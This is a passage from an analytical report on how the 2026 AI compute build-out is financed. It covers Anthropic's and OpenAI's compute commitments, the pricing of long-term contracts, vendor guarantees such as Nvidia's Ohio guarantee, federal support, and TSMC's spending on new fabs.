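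About $452 billion of the total falls before the end of 2030 and almost as much between 2031 and 2045. The table lists the largest supply contracts, with figures from Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, and Zinner (2026), *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*.

| Supplier | Amount ($ billion) | Period | How Anthropic can get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, cloud computing | At least 121.3 | 2026 to 2033 | If Google seriously breaches the contract and does not put it right |
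| Amazon, cloud computing | At least 110.0 | 2026 to 2036 | If Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft, cloud computing | At least 44.9 | 2026 to 2033 | If Microsoft does the same, or for any block of capacity it has not delivered |
| SpaceX, Nvidia chips | Up to 120.5 | 2026 to 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after initial periods that end in January and March 2027 |
| Google and others, Google chips | 125 to 150 (estimate) | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Payment depends on how much capacity arrives and how Anthropic uses it |

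The contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are take-or-pay. If Anthropic had spent only $70 billion with Google by 2033, it would have to pay roughly another $51 billion without getting any compute in return, subject to some adjustments. However, the suppliers can collect only after they deliver the capacity. Anthropic may cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft fails to provide, and Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the capacity it rents from other companies was arriving later than planned.

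The SpaceX contracts are nearly as large as Google's in nominal value but are much weaker commitments. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX finishes delivery, which should be in December 2026. If Anthropic gave notice as soon as it could, it would pay less than $22 billion from December until the contracts ended, out of a possible $120.5 billion. SpaceX can end the contracts on the same terms. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's prospectus, which describes using the same data centres to train its Grok models. If compute becomes scarcer, SpaceX could take the machines back for its own use or rent them to a customer who pays more, and Anthropic would have three months to replace them.

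Kahn's figure of at least $475 billion includes all of the $120.5 billion, which is a maximum. Without that amount, the October total was about $354 billion, and contracted revenue was 3% of that. AIStockWire's own count is $672 billion, of which it classifies $442 billion as non-cancellable and $218 billion as partly cancellable.

Leases explain much of the difference between that count and Anthropic's total of $900.9 billion. The total includes an estimated $451 billion of payments on leases that Anthropic had signed but had not started by the end of September. Anthropic can terminate some of these leases, and some depend on the landlord getting permits or finance. The unstarted leases include leases on chips from Broadcom, which *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) puts at $161 billion.

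Many of the leases belong to a plan called Anthropic Direct, in which partners find the land, power and buildings and run the data centres, and Anthropic rents them. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects the plan to give it long-term cost advantages and make it less dependent on cloud companies that also sell rival models. The plan also moves Anthropic closer to being an owner, because Anthropic, rather than a cloud company, has to find a new user for any data centre it no longer wants.

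### The price of a long commitment

Customers who commit for longer pay much less per year for compute. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, compared prices from company disclosures. Prices are per megawatt-year, meaning one year's use of computing equipment that draws a megawatt of power. Except where noted, the sellers are neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips.

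| How long the buyer is bound | Price ($ million per megawatt-year) | Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 months | About 40 | CoreWeave's short contracts, third quarter of 2026 |
| 90 days' notice after an initial period | 22 to 50 (HSBC's estimate) | SpaceX with Anthropic and Google |
| 3 years | More than 20 | IREN's recent contracts |
| 5 years | 18.2 to 18.7 | IREN with Nvidia |
| 5 years or more | 13.5 | Nscale's average |
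| 5 years | 9.7 | IREN with Microsoft |

The comparison is rough because the companies signed at different dates, for different chips, with customers of different financial strength. Some also count only the computers' power, while others may count the whole site's, including cooling. Google pays SpaceX more than twice as much per chip-hour as Anthropic does, on the same notice terms, so commitment length is clearly not the only influence on price. CoreWeave also renewed contracts for some older chips for three years at about the usual one-year price. But the price difference between the shortest and longest contracts, two to four times, is too large to dismiss.

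A builder gives up higher short-term prices when it signs a long contract, as IREN did with Microsoft. IREN spends $43 million to $45 million per megawatt, including $29 million for chips, and Microsoft pays about $48 million per megawatt over five years. That leaves $3 million to $5 million before power, staff and interest, so IREN will make little money unless the site still earns something after the contract ends. An owner renting at CoreWeave's short-term price would collect the same $48 million per megawatt in under 15 months.

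IREN accepts the lower price partly because the Microsoft contract lets it borrow at a lower rate. Like the cautious lender in the earlier example, its lenders charge less when the customer has stronger credit: about 7% on the debt behind the Microsoft contract and 9% on debt for customers with weaker credit. IREN's other customers also have to pay about half the cost of the chips in advance, compared with a third for Microsoft.

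The gap overstates what the industry pays to avoid demand risk. Short-term prices are high now because compute is scarce, and CoreWeave raised its prices by about 25% in July. A five-year contract also covers years when newer chips will have made today's less valuable, so its average price would be lower even if future demand were certain.

HSBC estimates that hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, earn $17 million to $18 million per megawatt-year, against the $9.7 million that Microsoft pays IREN. It attributes the difference to the hyperscalers' shorter contracts, broader range of cloud services and many smaller customers. Microsoft can commit to IREN for five years and sell on shorter contracts because it can replace customers who leave. In rough terms, Microsoft earns a good margin for taking the risk that customers leave, and IREN accepts less income to avoid that risk.

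Anthropic had too little compute under long-term contract in 2026. Demand for its coding and office products took it by surprise, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*, and it had to find capacity quickly. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion, half its compute bill, on short-term contracts. These cost "significantly more" than comparable long ones, according to the amended prospectus, quoted in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The short-term contracts and a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations helped turn an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter into a loss of $567 million in the third. If the same compute had cost half as much under long contracts, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.9 billion in the third quarter.

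### Suppliers who lend to their customer

Some of Anthropic's suppliers have also agreed to help finance its payments to them. Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes, which are promises to pay later, in place of rent on the chips Anthropic leases. The terms appear in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Anthropic can't draw any of the $42 billion in cash. The interest is 9% a year, or 13% on notes issued while Anthropic is in breach, and Broadcom adds it to the debt each quarter. At 9%, a debt left unpaid for five years would grow by 56%.

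This is vendor finance on a bigger scale than in the 1990s. Broadcom's commitment is about five times all the credit Lucent extended to its customers. But unlike the new telecoms carriers, Anthropic has a lot of cash and could pay most of its rent for some time without the notes.

Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares in 2026 and agreed to provide up to $20 billion more. It can delay some of that money if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Amazon bought about $5 billion of shares and offered up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity. Google may delay its money just when demand falls short, so its investment helps finance the expansion but, unlike a guarantee, gives little protection against a slump.

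If Anthropic failed, suppliers that own its shares would lose money on both the shares and the contracts. That gives them a reason to renegotiate a contract that Anthropic couldn't afford, as Pfizer and the European Commission did with theirs. Because the two losses would come together, a large minimum payment promised by Anthropic is also worth less to Google or Amazon than the same promise from an unrelated company with steady income.

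Lenders have looked for protection from companies other than the lab. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a reported plan, led by the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone, to raise about $36 billion of debt for a separate company that would buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom would support part of the chips' resale value for the lenders holding the safest debt. Nvidia and Google have also guaranteed payments for other companies' data centres.

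### What the cloud companies are owed

Amazon's cloud business had a backlog (contracted revenue it had not yet earned) of about $578 billion at the end of September 2026. Amazon had itself signed unconditional orders for about $160 billion of property and equipment (Sean, 2026, *Take-or-Pay vs Purchase Commitment*) and about $165 billion of leases that had not started. Its customers had therefore promised it more than it had promised the suppliers of its buildings and machines, whereas Anthropic has promised its compute suppliers more than its customers have promised it.

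Amazon's backlog depends heavily on the labs, though. Anthropic's minimum payments equal 19% of it. AIStockWire counts $248 billion of contracts between Amazon and the two labs, which would be 43% of the backlog if all of it qualified. Some of it probably doesn't, because AIStockWire values some contracts at the most the buyer might spend.

CoreWeave shows the same dependence on a smaller scale. Take-or-pay contracts provided 98% of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and its backlog of $103.7 billion equaled about ten years of sales at that quarter's pace. Customers typically pay 15% to 25% of a contract's value in advance. But two customers each accounted for 32% of the money CoreWeave was owed. CoreWeave has about ten years of sales under contract and Anthropic has eleven weeks, so the labs bear most of the uncertainty about whether people will keep using AI.

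The hyperscalers have bigger businesses to fall back on, but they also have much more to pay for than they did two years ago. Microsoft alone had $169 billion of purchase commitments for the year to June 2027, mainly for data centres, and another $35 billion committed to construction. The purchase commitments equal more than two thirds of the combined capital expenditure of all the large American technology companies in 2024. Google, one of the most profitable companies in the world, planned to raise $80 billion of outside money for its AI expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

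If customers left Anthropic for OpenAI, the cloud companies might lose little, because OpenAI would need more compute and could rent what Anthropic gave up. A general fall in demand would be much worse. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two largest buyers, would run short of money at the same time, and the capacity they gave back would be hard to rent out. Having many customers does little to protect a cloud company if most of its revenue comes from two businesses selling much the same product.

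Less is known about OpenAI, which has filed no prospectus. By AIStockWire's count, OpenAI has committed roughly $300 billion to Oracle and $250 billion to Microsoft. AIStockWire found no disclosed cancellation terms for $688 billion of OpenAI's $730 billion in commitments, so those contracts may be as strict as Anthropic's or much looser. The difference matters a great deal to Oracle, because all of its contracts with AI labs in that count are with OpenAI. In December 2026 Fortune reported that OpenAI's revenue growth rate was stagnating.

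### Whether revenue can keep up

Anthropic's revenue has so far grown much faster than its compute costs. It earned about $0.58 in revenue for each dollar it spent on compute in the first nine months of 2025, and about $1.77 in the same months of 2026. The table shows Anthropic's figures for the 2026 quarters.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue ($ billion) | Growth on previous quarter | Compute cost ($ billion) | Revenue per dollar of compute | Operating profit ($ billion) |
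|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.7 | +132% | 3.4 | 1.40 | −1.7 |
| Second | 11.6 | +144% | 5.6 | 2.08 | 1.0 |
| Third | 17.0 | +47% | 9.9 | 1.72 | −0.6 |

Compute costs here include training new models and running them for customers. The commitments that worry investors also helped produce these results. When demand rose faster than Anthropic had expected, the capacity it had reserved in advance cost no more, so a larger part of the extra revenue was profit.

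Shortages of compute have limited Anthropic more than a lack of customers. It paid high prices for short-term capacity in the third quarter because it had buyers for it, whereas most fibre strands were idle in 2001. However, growth slowed sharply in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes partly to stronger competition from OpenAI and others. Anthropic also estimated that price cuts had reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up again, and Sacra estimates that revenue was running at $80 billion a year by the end of October, up from the third quarter's pace of $68 billion.

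Anthropic has plenty of money for now. Mowshowitz notes that it had raised about $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Its operations generated $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026. In mid-November it planned an offering of 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, with existing shareholders selling about 3% of them, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Investor demand was strong enough that 980 million shares sold at $83 each, or about $81 billion, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Shareholders, unlike lenders, cannot ask for their money back if revenue disappoints, so they are better suited to bear the risk of weak customer demand.

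Anthropic has committed to spend an average of about $117 billion a year on compute from the end of the first 12 months until the end of 2030. By a rough calculation, its revenue would have to grow by about 5% a quarter from its third-quarter level to match that spending by the middle of the period, and by about 10% a quarter to still earn $1.72 for each dollar of compute. Both rates are far below the third quarter's 47%, but Anthropic would have to sustain that growth for almost three years, and it would need more growth if it bought additional compute.

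If revenue instead stopped growing at the third quarter's level, Anthropic would take in about $288 billion by the end of 2030 and owe $452 billion for compute. Its cash, short-term investments and money from the share sale total about $213 billion, which would cover that gap. But it also has to pay staff and other costs, which came to about $5.7 billion in the third quarter, excluding compute and the donation charge. If its payments were spread evenly, the money would run out during 2030. If revenue fell by half and stayed there, it would run out in early 2029. Cutting other costs, ending the SpaceX contracts or using financing from suppliers could delay this by a year or more.

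Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company planned its commitments around a low forecast of growth, near the tenth percentile of what it thought possible, so that it could still pay if demand disappointed. Anthropic has signed most of its largest contracts since then. The calculation above suggests that Anthropic has kept to this plan in the short run, since it could survive several years without growth. It is much less clear that the $449 billion due between 2031 and 2045 fits the plan, because a tenth-percentile forecast for those years would have to allow for AI models becoming so cheap that nobody makes much money selling them.

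## OpenAI's search for a guarantor, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI made its largest promises to buy compute before Anthropic made its own, and with much less revenue to support them. In late 2025 it had about $1.4 trillion of spending commitments over eight years and annualized revenue of about $20 billion, as Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in a letter to the company. A 2026 count found only $730 billion of signed contracts, so the larger figure probably included plans that OpenAI never signed or later dropped.

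A company that builds a data centre usually borrows against its tenant's promise to pay rent, often for 20 years. OpenAI had lost $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025, so lenders had reason to doubt its promise. It needed a guarantor with better credit. Its finance chief first suggested the American government. In August 2026 Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, became the guarantor for a campus in Ohio.

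### What OpenAI asked Washington for

On 27 October 2025 Christopher Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote to Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The table lists the main requests in the letter that involved public money or faster approvals (Lehane 2025).

| Request | Who would have benefited |
|---|---|
| Extend the tax credit for chip factories | Suppliers to chip factories, makers of transformers and the steel in them, makers of AI servers, and owners of AI data centres |
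| Grants, cost-sharing, loans and loan guarantees | Manufacturers of metals, semiconductor inputs and grid equipment, especially those competing with subsidised Chinese firms |
| Federal loans and grants for power lines | Companies building long-distance transmission |
| A strategic reserve of copper, aluminium, rare earths and semiconductor materials | Producers of those materials |
| Faster permits and environmental reviews | Developers of power plants, power lines and data centres |

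Only the tax credit would have put public money directly into data centres. It covers 35% of the cost of a qualifying chip factory. OpenAI and its partners planned to invest more than $400 billion in data centres over three years. If all of that investment had qualified, the credit could have been worth up to $140 billion. Most of it would have gone to the companies that own the buildings and machines, and OpenAI would have gained only if those owners charged it less rent.

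A credit of 35 on the plant that costs 100 would lower the chance of success the builder needs from 43% to 23%, but the builder would still lose 40 if demand failed. The reserve came closest to guaranteed demand because the government would have had to buy materials to fill it, but OpenAI did not ask the government to buy compute.

Lehane also wanted loan guarantees for manufacturers but did not mention them for data centres. OpenAI had been less specific in March 2025, when it told the same White House office that companies building AI infrastructure should get tax credits, loans and other government support.

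### The dispute over a "backstop"

On 5 November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told a Wall Street Journal interviewer that the federal government could provide "the backstop, the guarantee" that would allow companies to finance chips for data centres. She replied "Exactly" when the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment.

The problem Friar described was real, because chips lose value quickly and a cautious lender will advance only part of their cost. But a federal guarantee would have left taxpayers with the loss if demand for compute fell, while OpenAI's shareholders kept the gains if it held.

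After a public outcry, Friar withdrew the word "backstop". The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote, "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers", according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025). He added that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions, and said OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees only for chip factories in the United States.

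In the same post Altman suggested that governments might build and own AI infrastructure, provided they also received the profits. The American government did something similar in 1940, when it paid for aircraft factories and leased them to manufacturers.

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout. He argued that the country had several companies developing frontier models, so if one failed others would take its place. That argument is weaker in a general slump, when all the labs would be short of money.

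Warren wrote to Sacks and Kratsios on 18 November, asking them to promise that the government would not prop up AI companies with public money. Sacks had not replied when she wrote to Altman on 28 January 2026. She noted that Altman had refused guarantees for OpenAI's own data centres, but not loans and guarantees for the AI industry as a whole. Given its commitments, OpenAI would gain a great deal from such industry-wide support. She asked which kinds of federal aid OpenAI had requested, and whether it would share any resulting profits with the public.

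Warren also estimated that OpenAI's commitments exceeded its likely revenue by up to $300 billion. She assumed revenue of $100 billion in 2028 and $200 billion a year from 2029 to 2033. Her estimate leaves out the $90 billion that OpenAI expected to earn in 2026 and 2027, which would narrow the gap. It also leaves out staff and every other cost, which would widen it. She objected to the public carrying the risk while executives and investors kept the rewards, not to tax credits and loan guarantees as such.

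### Nvidia's guarantee for the Ohio campus

In July 2026 Nvidia was considering a guarantee of $250 billion for a campus in southern Ohio that OpenAI would rent, and another $350 billion to finance the chips (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt*). Some of Nvidia's investors were nervous. Alan Howard, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, thought Nvidia had been "sticking their neck out a bit too far" and should share the risk with banks and investment firms (Patrizio, 2026, *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*).

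Nvidia announced a smaller agreement on 17 August (Nvidia, 2026). SB Energy, which is backed by the Japanese investor SoftBank, will build and own the campus and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for the first 4.25 gigawatts of computing capacity and has an option to support the remaining 3.75 gigawatts. In return, the site will use only Nvidia's computing equipment. Nvidia also agreed to invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy.

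Most of the reduction from $250 billion came from guaranteeing less of the campus. If Nvidia had guaranteed the first 4.25 gigawatts at the rate discussed in July, the cap would have been about $133 billion. If it exercises its option at the rate agreed in August, the total will rise to almost $200 billion.

Nvidia's guarantee applies if OpenAI defaults on a lease or becomes insolvent. According to *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026), SB Energy must then look for another tenant at the same price. If it can't find one, it must try to sell the site, and Nvidia pays only the shortfall between the best offer and a guaranteed minimum value. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap* reports that this value includes the costs of the data centres, power and transmission. For example, if the value is 100 and the best offer is 60, Nvidia pays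 40. OpenAI has agreed to repay Nvidia, but would probably repay very little if it were insolvent.

Nvidia's support covers defined parts of the lease and power payments as well as the site's value, according to its *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*. Dina stresses that Nvidia is backing the value of the buildings and not OpenAI's rent, but the difference is smaller than it sounds. The owner can call on the support only if OpenAI fails, and will need it only if nobody else wants the site at a price that covers the guaranteed value. SB Energy and its lenders have therefore passed much of the risk of a general fall in demand to Nvidia.

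Nvidia estimates that each generation of its equipment at the site could bring in $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue. At its recent gross margin of about 75%, that would be $112 billion to $150 billion of gross profit. Nvidia could therefore pay the whole guarantee from one generation's gross profit and have a little left over. But while chips are scarce, it could probably sell many of the same chips to other customers, so the guarantee may mainly have secured a site and kept OpenAI from filling it with a competitor's chips.

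### The limits that Kress described

Jensen Huang, who had led Nvidia since its founding, resigned suddenly in November 2026. *Nvidia's earnings boom meets a governance test* (Estrada, 2026) reports that Colette Kress, the finance chief, became interim chief executive and that the board ruled out Huang's return. Huang had championed Nvidia's support for its customers. The title of The Information's *Interim Nvidia CEO Colette Kress Has Tried to Tame Nvidia's Riskiest Bets* suggests that she was more cautious.

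On 17 November Kress reported that the most Nvidia could have to pay under all its guarantees had risen to $118 billion, from $108.5 billion a quarter earlier. International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026) reports that Nvidia must pay only if a partner defaults and other conditions are met, and that Kress promised to stay selective about future financing. The Ohio guarantee accounts for $105 billion of the total, so guarantees for other partners had grown from $3.5 billion to about $13 billion in three months.

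Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026) reports Kress as saying that Nvidia's support begins only once a customer's financing, land, power and compute purchases are under way, and applies this further condition to the Ohio campus as well. The August terms already restricted when the guarantee would apply. Kress said in a statement quoted by Jon Peddie Research that it would take effect in phases as data centres became ready for service, with the first phase expected in Nvidia's 2029 financial year, which begins in early 2028.

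Nvidia had paid nothing under its guarantees by 25 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). This is weak evidence of how risky the Ohio guarantee is, because the first data centres there will not open until 2028.

### Why a supplier's guarantee is weaker than a state's

Nvidia earned a net profit of $65.3 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. The $118 billion ceiling is less than two quarters' profit at that rate.

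The comparison is less comforting in a slump. Data-centre products brought in 93% of Nvidia's revenue that quarter. If demand for compute fell far enough for OpenAI to default and for the Ohio site to find no other tenant, customers would also be buying far fewer chips. The ceiling would equal almost four quarters' profit if Nvidia earned what it did a year earlier, $31.9 billion a quarter. It would equal nine quarters' profit if profit fell by 80% from its present level, roughly as far as Lucent's revenue fell after the telecoms boom.

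If OpenAI defaulted, Nvidia would have other losses at the same time. It owns shares in OpenAI, Anthropic, SB Energy and several neoclouds. It also expects OpenAI to buy about $600 billion of its equipment by 2030 if the Ohio campus expands fully, and it would lose some of those sales. Lucent and the other equipment makers of the 1990s had the same problem with their loans to telecom carriers.

A national government also loses revenue in a recession, but its income comes from the whole economy and it can usually borrow more when private companies can't. It may also want the output for its own use. The American government wanted bombers in 1943 whether or not anyone else did, while Nvidia has no comparable use for several gigawatts of compute.

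Nvidia will also be less able to make new promises when the industry needs them most. An early sign of this came in October 2026. Parekh (2026) reports in the newsletter *AI* that shares in the neoclouds CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN fell by 15% to 20% in a week, while the yield on CoreWeave's bonds rose above 15%. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* compared Nvidia to a central bank for companies that buy its chips, and asked how much further Nvidia would go. Nvidia cannot create money in a crisis as a central bank can, so it has to earn or borrow it.

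The Information's total included up to $164.5 billion of guarantees and other commitments. If it counted all $108.5 billion of guarantees that Nvidia had disclosed by then, about $56 billion was in other forms, including promises to buy capacity. Those promises are closer to guaranteed demand than the Ohio agreement. For example, CoreWeave disclosed an order from Nvidia in September 2025 that was initially worth $6.3 billion. Until April 2032, Nvidia must buy capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to others.

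Nvidia can reply that its risk is far smaller than the guarantee's cap suggests, because the guarantee starts in phases between 2028 and 2030. OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028, so if the guarantee grows in line with capacity, Nvidia would initially cover about $20 billion. Its exposure falls as OpenAI pays rent, and Universal Asset Owners (2026) reports that the guarantee ends early if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory credit rating. Nvidia also argues that many other companies could use a site built for its chips, which is a good answer unless demand falls generally.

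These points make it very unlikely that the guarantee would bankrupt Nvidia. But some of the terms that protect Nvidia put the builders at risk. If demand collapsed in 2027, Nvidia would owe nothing on the Ohio campus, and the companies that had financed half-finished data centres would have to recover their money some other way. By contrast, the American government paid aircraft makers for unfinished work when it cancelled their contracts.

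### Google's backing for Anthropic

Google has similarly backed Anthropic's leases on data centres in Kentucky. In August 2025 it had already guaranteed up to $3.2 billion of rent that the neocloud Fluidstack owed to TeraWulf, a bitcoin miner that had moved into data centres. Google received the right to buy about 14% of TeraWulf.

Google is a better guarantor than Nvidia in one respect, because it earns most of its revenue from advertising, which would survive a fall in demand for compute. But it is also Anthropic's shareholder and cloud supplier, so if Anthropic failed, Google would lose money in both roles when the landlords in Kentucky were also asking it for the rent.

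Several promises that look independent also depend on the same few companies. Google, Nvidia and Broadcom are both the main suppliers of AI chips and the main companies backing AI labs with their own credit.

### What Washington has given instead

The federal government has made data centres cheaper and quicker to build and helped pay for their electricity, but it has not promised to pay for compute that nobody wants.

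The largest help with the cost of servers and chips comes from a tax law passed in July 2025, which lets a company deduct their whole cost from its taxable income in the year it starts using them. In 1940, Congress gave aircraft makers a similar deduction that took longer to claim. The 2025 deduction is worth most to companies that already make large profits, such as Microsoft and Google, and little to a lab that is losing money.

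The Energy Department has lent money to electric utilities or guaranteed their loans. In October 2025 it guaranteed $1.6 billion of borrowing by a subsidiary of American Electric Power to rebuild about 5,000 miles of power lines in Ohio and four other states. The next month it lent $1 billion to restart a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Microsoft has agreed to buy the reactor's electricity for 20 years. In February 2026 the department announced $26.5 billion of loans to two utilities in Georgia and Alabama, where data centres are a large source of new demand.

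If the data centres use less power than the utilities expect, the utilities will try to recover the cost from their other customers, including households. The government is less exposed than households because it will lose money only if a utility can't repay.

The government is more directly involved in the Ohio campus, where it has provided land and helped to arrange finance for the power supply, while Nvidia guarantees part of the site's value. In March 2026 the Energy Department announced a partnership to develop the campus on the site of a closed uranium enrichment plant, according to Newsday (2026). The campus covers both private and federal land. It needs at least 9.2 gigawatts of new gas-fired power, for which Universal Asset Owners lists $33.3 billion of Japanese funding, part of the investment that Japan promised the United States in a trade agreement. SB Energy and SoftBank have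 agreed to spend at least $4.2 billion on the regional grid, under an arrangement meant to protect other electricity customers.

In August 2026 the SEC granted an exemption for data-centre bonds. An exemption can make bonds cheaper or easier to sell, but it does not commit the government to repay them, so investors still bear the loss if tenants stop paying.

In its October 2025 letter, OpenAI endorsed the SPEED Act, which would shorten federal environmental reviews. The House passed the bill by 221 votes to 196 in December 2025 and sent it to the Senate. Faster reviews would reduce demand risk a little by shortening lead times.

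### Whether this is a bailout

Some critics think that a bailout has already begun. In November 2025 Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak, who lead the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, published a Wall Street Journal article headlined "You May Already Be Bailing Out the AI Business". On this view, the government can move risk to the public without signing a guarantee, by lending to utilities, giving up tax revenue and relaxing bond rules, and each step encourages companies to build more than they otherwise would. If demand then falls, pension funds and electricity customers will share the losses, and the industry will be so large that politicians will find it hard to refuse a rescue.

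Defenders can answer that none of these measures would save a failing AI company. A bailout pays creditors or shareholders after an investment goes wrong. Tax deductions and faster permits are available to many other industries, and new power lines will be useful even if fewer data centres open. The utilities have to repay their loans. Many governments also support industries they consider strategic without promising to rescue them.

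The defenders are right that no federal measure described here legally commits the government to pay OpenAI's rent if OpenAI stops paying. The measures are subsidies and help with electricity, and like the grant in the earlier example, they leave the builder with the loss if demand fails. The critics have a better case about who bears the cost of the surrounding investment, especially the power plants, which will last much longer than any lab's contract for chips.

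One official's denial can't settle whether the government would step in during a crisis. Investors demanded a yield of more than 15% to hold CoreWeave's bonds in October 2026, which they probably would not have done if they were confident that Washington would rescue the whole industry. They may still expect it to rescue the largest labs or banks, but not a neocloud like CoreWeave.

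## TSMC's spending on new fabs, 2022 to 2026

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design chips and pay TSMC, a Taiwanese company, to make them. TSMC is the largest of these contract chipmakers, which are called foundries. It has to start building a fab years before anyone knows how much compute people will buy. Governments have subsidised some of its fabs, but those subsidies don't bring in orders for chips.

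TSMC was slow to respond to the AI boom. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. TSMC's capital expenditure was about $36 billion that year, and the company cut it in both 2023 and 2024. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held in January. The 2023 figure is the three-year total of $101 billion that TSMC gave on the same call, minus the figures for 2024 and 2025.

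| Year | Capital expenditure ($ billion) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 36 | – |
| 2023 | About 30 | −17% |
| 2024 | 29.8 | −2% |
| 2025 | 40.9 | +37% |
| 2026 (plan) | 60 to 64 | +52% at the midpoint |

The large American technology companies increased their spending sooner. Their annualised spending in the first nine months of 2025 was about 50% higher than in 2024, by Carpinelli and colleagues' figures. The two growth rates are not strictly comparable, because the technology companies also pay for buildings, power equipment, memory and Nvidia's profits. TSMC can also raise output without new fabs, for example by converting equipment from its 5-nanometre process to the newer 3-nanometre one. But these methods were not enough. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, point out that TSMC's spending did not pass its old peak until 2025, and by early 2026 a lack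 of chips was holding back the building of data centres.

TSMC raised its spending plans during 2026 as its sales forecast rose. The April and July plans come from TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) and *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), and the October plan comes from Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). The last column is the midpoint of the planned range (for April, the top) divided by TSMC's expected revenue.

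| Month in 2026 | Planned capital expenditure ($ billion) | Forecast sales growth | Spending as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 52 to 56 | Close to 30% | 34% |
| April | Near the top of 52 to 56 | Above 30% | 35% |
| July | 60 to 64 | Slightly above 40% | 36% |
| October | 60 to 64 | 44% | 35% |

TSMC spent 33% to 34% of its revenue on new capacity in 2024 and 2025, and its spending has jumped mainly because its sales have. It is expanding quickly, but only about as quickly as sales to its present customers can fund.

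The unchanged plan in October is weak evidence of caution, because by then TSMC had little room to spend more. It had spent $40.6 billion in the first nine months, so it needed at least $19.4 billion in the fourth quarter to reach the bottom of its range. Its largest quarter of the year had been $15.7 billion, and chipmaking equipment was in short supply. The 2027 budget will be a better test of whether TSMC is cautious. Wallstreetcn's report on the October call gives forecasts of $85 billion from Goldman Sachs and $90 billion from UBS, against an analyst average of $75 billion.

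### What an empty fab costs

A fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, told analysts in January 2026 that the year's spending would add almost nothing to output that year and only a little in 2027. The spending was meant to raise output in 2028 and 2029.

Nearly all of a fab's cost comes before its first sale. Bajarin (2026), in *The Reordering To AI/HPC*, estimates that a fab costs about $30 billion to build and loses money when its utilisation falls below 75% to 80%. A steelworks that loses orders can buy less ore, but a foundry's buildings and machines depreciate whether or not it has orders. On Bajarin's estimate, if all costs were fixed, a fab with revenue of 100 a year when full would have costs of 75 to 80 a year. At half utilisation it would lose 25 to 30 a year, and more if prices also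 fell.

According to Bajarin, a new process also barely breaks even in its first two years. Most of the profit comes in the fourth and fifth, when fewer chips are faulty and TSMC has depreciated much of the equipment. A process that began production in 2028 would therefore earn most of its profit in 2031 and 2032. TSMC needs to know what demand will be in those years, but its customers can't predict it.

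Bajarin estimated in January that TSMC could have used three or four more fabs just to meet current demand. They would have cost $90 billion to $120 billion, about as much as TSMC spent in total between 2023 and 2025. He thought it was reasonable for TSMC to hold back, since it could not know whether those fabs would still be full four years later.

TSMC as a whole is much safer than any one new fab. In the third quarter of 2026 its costs were about 41% of its revenue, so its sales could have fallen by more than half before it made an operating loss, even if its costs hadn't fallen at all. It also had $126 billion in cash and securities. On these figures, it could probably survive building several fabs too many, though its profits would suffer for years. Wei warned in January that careless investment would be "a big disaster" for TSMC.

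### How Wei checked the demand

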